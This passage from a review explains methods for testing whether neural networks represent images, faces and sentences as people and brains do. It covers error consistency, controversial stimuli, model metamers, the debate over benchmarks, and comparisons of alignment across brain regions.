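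The nearest-neighbour measure that Huh and colleagues used raises the same issue. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a surfing photograph may be the only other picture of a surfer. A large collection may contain hundreds of surfers, so two networks will give the photograph the same nearest neighbour only if they also represent details such as pose and viewpoint similarly. If agreement stays high as the collection grows, that is evidence that the networks share fine distinctions, but if it falls, they may share only broad groups.

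Saha and colleagues also compared the aligned networks with human judgments of how well captions fitted photographs. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.54, close to CLIP's 0.57. Experts rated each caption on a scale from unrelated to a perfect match, so a model could do fairly well just by separating unrelated captions from relevant ones. Both tests used ordinary photographs, so they do not show whether the agreement extends to drawings or artificial patterns.

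### Recognising distorted images

The evidence on recognition is more favourable to networks. People once recognised objects in noisy, blurred or otherwise distorted pictures much more accurately than networks did, but the gap has largely closed. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best networks matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets of distorted images they tested, although the networks and people tended to make mistakes on different images.

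To measure whether two observers make mistakes on the same images, researchers use error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{A-E}{1-E}$$

Here *A* is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and *E* is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a network and a person are each right 80% of the time. Then *E* is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If half of each observer's errors are on images the other also gets wrong, *A* is 0.80 and κ is about 0.38. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a human ceiling close to that, at about 0.39.

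To examine how training affects this score, Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks of one design to classify images, to model which images are likely to occur, or to do both in varying proportions. On distorted images, the networks trained to do both matched people's errors best. They also did best on the study's five other tests, which included predicting how people's answers to ambiguous pictures are distributed. These were small research networks, so their scores do not show how close today's leading models are to people.

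The reason for the improvement is uncertain. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a finding by Wolff and colleagues (2026) that removing fine detail from a classifier's input can reproduce part of the human-like behaviour seen in networks that model images. Some of the closer match with people may therefore come from ignoring fine detail rather than from a more human-like understanding of objects.

Even if a network and a person got exactly the same images wrong, that would not show that they find the same images similar. As in the XOR example, two systems can give the same answers and still have different geometries. One network might place noisy photographs of dogs near other photographs of the same breed, while another groups them by how noisy they are. Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer was given, so a person who mistakes a dog for a cat counts as agreeing with a network that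 mistakes it for a truck.

Progress on distorted images is therefore consistent with the poor match that Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found on artificial shapes. A network recognizes an image if it puts it on the right side of a category boundary, but a similarity score also depends on where the image lies relative to all the other images.

Human data on distorted images can also be unreliable. If the distortions are mild, people make too few errors for a reliable comparison. For example, if a person and a network each make two errors on 100 images, κ is about −0.02 if they share no errors and 0.49 if they share one. If the distortions are so severe that people are only guessing, their errors are random and even two people will not agree. The comparison works best at levels of distortion where people make many mistakes but still tend to make them on the same images.

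## Which stimuli would show a disagreement?

Researchers who blur or distort images usually don't know in advance whether the networks they are comparing will respond differently to the changes. If the networks all respond alike, no amount of human data on those images can show which one is closest to people. Ordinary photographs have the same problem, because very different networks often get similar scores on them.

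### Nine networks, one result

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine networks with scans of 24 people's inferior temporal (IT) cortex. All nine had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, but they ranged from AlexNet, with 8 layers, to DenseNet-201, with 201. The stimuli were 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places, balanced between animate and inanimate.

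The researchers fitted each network to the brain data in two stages. For each layer, they found the 100 principal components that varied most across a separate set of photographs, built a dissimilarity matrix from each component, and gave each matrix a weight of zero or more. They then combined the layers in the same way. They always tested the result on people and images left out of the fitting.

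The trained networks explained about a fifth of the explainable variance without the weights on components, and an average of 48% with them. Fitting the weights also removed most of the differences between networks. Eight of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than people differ from one another before the fitting, and none did afterwards. Neither a network's depth nor its accuracy at classifying photographs predicted how well it matched the brain.

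Storrs and colleagues conclude that what these networks have in common matters more than their differences. But the experiment may have been unable to detect the differences. The scans were so noisy that even a perfect model would have correlated with one person's matrix at only about 0.4, and each test used 12 images, which form 66 pairs. Half the images were animate and half inanimate, so every network that separates the two had an easy source of agreement.

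### Can the analysis find the right network?

With human data, nobody knows which network should win. Avitan and Golan therefore replaced the people with networks, so that they knew the right answer. They used the 20 networks and the THINGS odd-one-out task described earlier, and followed these steps:

1. Fit each network to 4.5 million human choices, using linear probing with a full matrix.
2. Adjust each network's temperature so that its simulated answers vary as much as people's do.
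3. Choose one network as the source and draw a synthetic answer from its probabilities for each triplet.
4. Fit all 20 networks, including the source, to the synthetic answers from scratch.
5. Test them on images left out of the fitting. The analysis succeeds if the source predicts the synthetic answers best.

With a few thousand triplets, the analysis identified the source less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With 100,000 triplets, it succeeded less than half the time. The rate then levelled off and was still below 80% with 4.2 million triplets.

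Differences in network size did not explain the errors. Networks with more units have more weights to adjust, but reducing every network to 500 principal components did not raise the success rate. Adding ten more networks lowered it to about 70%. Even when Avitan and Golan counted a result as correct if the best predictor had the same kind of training as the source (with labels, without labels, or with images and text), the success rate was only 73.7%.

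The errors also favoured particular networks. The analysis often identified OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 design as the source of answers that another network had produced. It also had one of the highest scores on the real human choices. That score is weaker evidence of similarity to people than it seems, because this CLIP tends to score well whichever network produced the answers.

### How fitting hides differences

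A simple case shows why fitting makes networks harder to tell apart. Suppose two networks represent only size and colour. Network A responds twice as strongly to size as to colour, and network B does the reverse. If two items differ by *s* in size and *c* in colour, their squared distances are

$$d_A^2=4s^2+c^2\qquad d_B^2=s^2+4c^2$$

Without fitting, two pairs of items are enough to distinguish the networks. For a pair that differs by one unit of size and a pair that differs by one unit of colour, A gives squared distances of 4 and 1, and B gives 1 and 4. If people weight the two features equally, linear probing will halve the size feature in A and the colour feature in B, so both networks will give a squared distance of $s^2+c^2$ for every pair, and no stimulus can separate them.

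Real networks do not have identical features, so fitting removes only part of the difference. Consistent with this example, Avitan and Golan found that the analysis was more likely to miss a source if fitting it to human choices had changed its geometry a lot, or if its fitted features varied along many dimensions.

They then repeated the simulations with less flexible fitting, down to zero-shot evaluation, which has no fitted weights. With more flexible fitting, the networks predicted human choices better, but the analysis identified the source less often. The choice of method therefore depends on the question. Zero-shot evaluation is better for telling networks apart, and it tests the geometry each one learned. Linear probing tests whether a network has features from which a human-like geometry could be built.

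The exact success rates apply only to these networks and this task, and Avitan and Golan did not simulate brain recordings. The simulations were easier than real research in one respect, because the source of the answers was always among the candidates, which is never the case when people supply the answers.

Avitan and Golan suggest limiting the fitted weights more strictly, using networks whose training already gives them more human-like representations, and choosing better stimuli. They recommend triplets on which the networks' predictions differ most, because millions of random triplets did not solve the problem.

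### Controversial digits and sentences

Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte introduced controversial stimuli in 2020. Their first experiment used networks that recognise handwritten digits:

1. Choose two networks and a different digit for each, such as 3 and 7.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Change the pixels little by little until the first network is confident that the image shows a 3 and the second is confident that it shows a 7.
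4. Ask people to judge how likely it is that the image contains each digit.

If people see only a 3, the image is evidence against the second network. If they see no digit at all, it is evidence against both. On ordinary handwritten digits, both networks would nearly always agree with people, so the test could not distinguish between the networks.

Networks predicted people's judgments better when they had learned what images of each digit look like than when they had learned only to assign labels. The result was similar for small photographs of objects. But no network fully explained people's judgments in either experiment.

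In 2023, Golan and other colleagues applied the idea to language. They looked for pairs of sentences where two language models disagreed about which was more likely to occur. They created some pairs by changing words and found others in existing text, then asked people to choose the more likely sentence. Of the nine models they tested, GPT-2 agreed with people most often, but it also made clear errors. All nine models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones, but the procedure works for any model that assigns probabilities to sentences.

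### Faces designed to separate six networks

Those experiments compared labels and probabilities. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to similarity. It compared six networks that shared the VGG-16 design but were trained differently. One had learned to classify objects, two to identify faces, and two to compress and reconstruct pictures of faces. The sixth had learned inverse rendering, which means inferring the settings a graphics program used to draw a picture.

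The researchers made their stimuli with such a program, the Basel Face Model, whose settings control the shape and surface of a face. This let them calculate how a small change to a face would affect the dissimilarities in every network, then adjust the faces to make the networks disagree.

To decide which set of faces was best, they took a Bayesian approach, which starts from a probability *p*(*m*) that each network *m* is the best model of people. With six networks and no data yet, each probability is one sixth. They then looked for the set that maximised

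$$U=\sum_m p(m)\,f\!\left(a_m-b_m\right),\qquad f(x)=-e^{-10x}$$

Here $a_m$ measures how well a separately trained copy of network *m* predicts *m*'s dissimilarities, and $b_m$ measures how well the best other network predicts them. The function *f* penalises stimulus sets on which another network does nearly as well as the copy, or better.

For example, suppose that on ordinary faces the copy correlates with the network at 0.95 and the best rival at 0.93. Then *f* is −0.82. If the correlations on another set are 0.90 and 0.40, *f* is −0.007, which is much better. The second set is more useful even though the copy scores slightly lower on it, because the rival's score drops much further.

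Golan and colleagues compared three sets of 144 faces, each divided into 72 pairs:

- The random set contained faces drawn at random from the face model.
- The systematic set ranged evenly from identical pairs to pairs that were as different as the researchers' limits allowed.
- The controversial set contained the faces chosen to maximise *U*.

Thirty people judged each set. In each trial, they placed six pairs along a line from "identical" to "maximally different".

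On the random and systematic sets, no network did significantly better than all the others. On the controversial set, the network trained on inverse rendering did better than each of the other five. A second controversial set, generated from a different starting point, gave the same result.

People agreed closely about the systematic set, so its noise ceiling was high, and all six networks came close to that ceiling. A researcher who used only this set might have concluded that all six were nearly perfect models of how people see faces. The set contained obvious extremes, which probably helped people and networks rank the pairs in the same order, as a mixture of animals and vehicles would.

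The winning network had an advantage because it was trained to recover the settings of the same face model that produced the stimuli. Golan and colleagues acknowledge this and propose repeating the test with faces from other kinds of generator.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Controversial stimuli reveal differences between candidate networks, but they may miss an error that all the candidates share. A model metamer tests a single network. It is an artificial stimulus that produces nearly the same activations in one layer of a network as a natural stimulus does. Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested metamers for networks that process images and networks that process sound in 2023. For images, the procedure is:

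1. Record a layer's activations, $h(x)$, for a natural image *x*.
2. Start with an image of noise, *x*′.
3. Change its pixels to make $\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert^2$ as small as possible.
4. Check that the network puts both images in the same category.
5. Ask people which category the new image belongs to.

If a network ignores only what people also ignore, people should recognise its metamers. For many networks, metamers made from late layers were completely unrecognisable to people. Some changes to training made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did. Other networks also often failed to recognise one network's metamers, so each network seems to ignore some properties that people and other networks do not.

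The network responds in nearly the same way to a photograph of a dog and to its metamer, but people see only meaningless texture in the metamer. If a stimulus set contains only photographs, its dissimilarity matrix cannot show this difference. Feather and colleagues also found that a network's score on standard brain comparisons did not predict how recognisable its metamers were.

Metamers test for only one kind of disagreement, in which the network ignores something that people notice. Adversarial examples test for the opposite kind, in which a change to an image is too small for people to notice but makes the network give a different answer.

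### Benchmarks or controlled experiments?

A benchmark is a fixed set of data on which researchers score and rank many models. In 2023, a psychology journal published a long debate about whether such rankings show how human vision works. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, the article by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues that started the debate, distinguishes prediction-based experiments from controlled ones. In prediction-based experiments, researchers give a model one score averaged over images that vary in many ways at once. In controlled experiments, they change one property and see whether the model and people respond to the change in the same way.

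Bowers and colleagues raise three objections to relying on prediction. First, they argue that good predictions do not show that two systems work alike. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, and networks that respond only to an added patch of pixels can match recordings from monkeys, as in the mimic effect. Second, they argue that researchers cannot learn from an overall score how to improve a model. Third, they object that benchmarks that use photographs exclude theories that cannot take photographs as input, even if those theories explain many experimental findings.

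Bowers and colleagues criticize how Brain-Score, a widely used collection of benchmarks, handles human responses to many kinds of altered image, such as line drawings. The original researchers used the alterations to test particular hypotheses, but the benchmark averages over them and so discards what each one revealed. When Bowers and colleagues wrote, Brain-Score's two benchmarks for V1 correlated at only 0.42 across models. One network scored 0.783 on one of them, ranking in the top 10, and 0.245 on the other, ranking outside the top 110.

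Several researchers defended prediction. *Let's move forward* (2023) argues that Bowers and colleagues reject the leading models without offering alternatives, and that testing one phenomenon at a time would fragment the field. It proposes adding more comparisons to the shared benchmarks. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) see networks as a chance to build one framework that covers many psychological findings. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) hold that models should both predict and explain, and that many of today's failures will soon disappear. Networks have largely caught up with people's accuracy on distorted images, which supports their point about progress.

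Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reply in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* that they do not want to abandon neural networks. They point out that controlled experiments also test predictions, but ones designed to rule out other explanations. They also cite Rust and Movshon's argument that natural images are too complex and poorly understood for well-controlled experiments.

Two commentators, Love and Mok, cited a study that went beyond correlation by replacing the activations in one layer of a network with values derived from people's brain activity. The network still recognised objects better than chance, which they took as evidence of similar representations. Bowers and colleagues replied that its accuracy fell from about 80% to less than 10% in one experiment, and from about 58% to less than 2% in another. They added that a confound could explain the remaining accuracy.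 For example, if shape and texture vary together in the images, shape information from the brain could stand in for texture information in the network.

Bowers and colleagues are right that an average score on ordinary images is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The ties between different networks, the failures to identify a known source, and the confounds all support this. But their critics have a good reason to want models that can process images, because researchers can make controversial stimuli only for models that respond to any image they are given. Researchers also need controlled experiments to explain the results from controversial stimuli. A pair of faces may show that a network disagrees with people, but not whether the shape of the jaw or the colour of the skin caused the disagreement.

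### Comparing patterns across brain regions

Researchers can also separate tied networks by analysing responses to ordinary stimuli more strictly. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video models with brain scans of ten people who watched short video clips. For most brain regions, several quite different models did about as well as the best one. With regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

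Höfling and colleagues propose that a model of a brain region should also relate to other regions the same way that region does. For example, they compare one person's V1 with every visual region in another person's brain, which gives a list of scores called an alignment pattern. They then compare the model's best layer for V1 with the same regions to get a second list, and correlate the two.

In an invented example, one person's V1 has similarity scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 with another person's V1, V2 and a higher region. For the same three regions, model A scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and model B scores 0.5, 0.45 and 0.55. Both models match V1 equally well, but the correlation with the first person's three scores is 1 for model A and −0.5 for model B. Model B matches all three regions about equally, so its score for V1 reflects nothing specific to V1.

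The brain patterns were consistent from person to person, but no model reproduced them as well as another person's brain did. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models, had the highest overall scores but did poorly on this test for most brain regions. Requiring a model to do well on both measures ruled out most of the tied candidates.

This approach needs no artificial stimuli and can be applied to existing recordings, but its results still depend on the video clips. If a confound in the clips affects several brain regions in the same way it affects a model's layers, the patterns could match because of the confound. The approach also requires recordings from many regions, so it cannot be used with similarity judgments alone.

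### Do failures on artificial stimuli matter?

People rarely encounter images like the ones in these experiments. If a network agrees with people on 90% of ordinary items and no controversial ones, and one in a thousand everyday items is controversial, it agrees with people on 89.9% of everyday items overall. Its failures on controversial items hardly matter to someone who wants software to sort holiday photographs.

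Rare failures matter more if the claim is that the network represents things as people do, because that claim covers unusual stimuli as well as common ones. They also matter if the stimuli are not chosen at random. A program that searches for images that produce an extreme response in a network will find rare failures much more often than a person taking photographs would.

People's representations differ too, so a network should not have to match any one person perfectly. Golan and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the networks with a noise ceiling. An artificial stimulus cannot show which network is more human-like if people disagree about it as much as the networks do.

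Stimuli that look ordinary can also produce disagreement. Golan and colleagues kept every setting of their controversial faces within two standard deviations of the average face, and some of the controversial sentences came from existing text. Researchers could search a large collection of photographs for triplets on which networks disagree. Li and Mur (2023), in *Neural networks need real-world behavior*, recommend tasks that are both well controlled and increasingly realistic.

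Even natural stimuli are no longer a representative sample once researchers select them for disagreement. Golan and colleagues compare controversial stimuli to a magnifying glass and use scores on them only to compare models. A new network might do well on an old controversial set only because nobody designed the set to expose that network's errors.

The choice of stimuli should therefore depend on the question:

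| Stimuli | Question they can answer |
|---|---|
| A random sample from a defined population | How closely do the network and people agree on average? |
| Matched items, such as a snake and a rope | Does a particular property explain the agreement? |
| Controversial stimuli | Which candidate is closest to people where the candidates differ? |
| Metamers | Does the network ignore differences that people notice? |

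Only a random sample can measure average agreement. The other three test whether the representations are the same, but are better at disproving this than confirming it. A search for disagreements can miss some, so a network that passes may still fail on other stimuli. Golan and colleagues note that their method does not guarantee the best possible set of faces.
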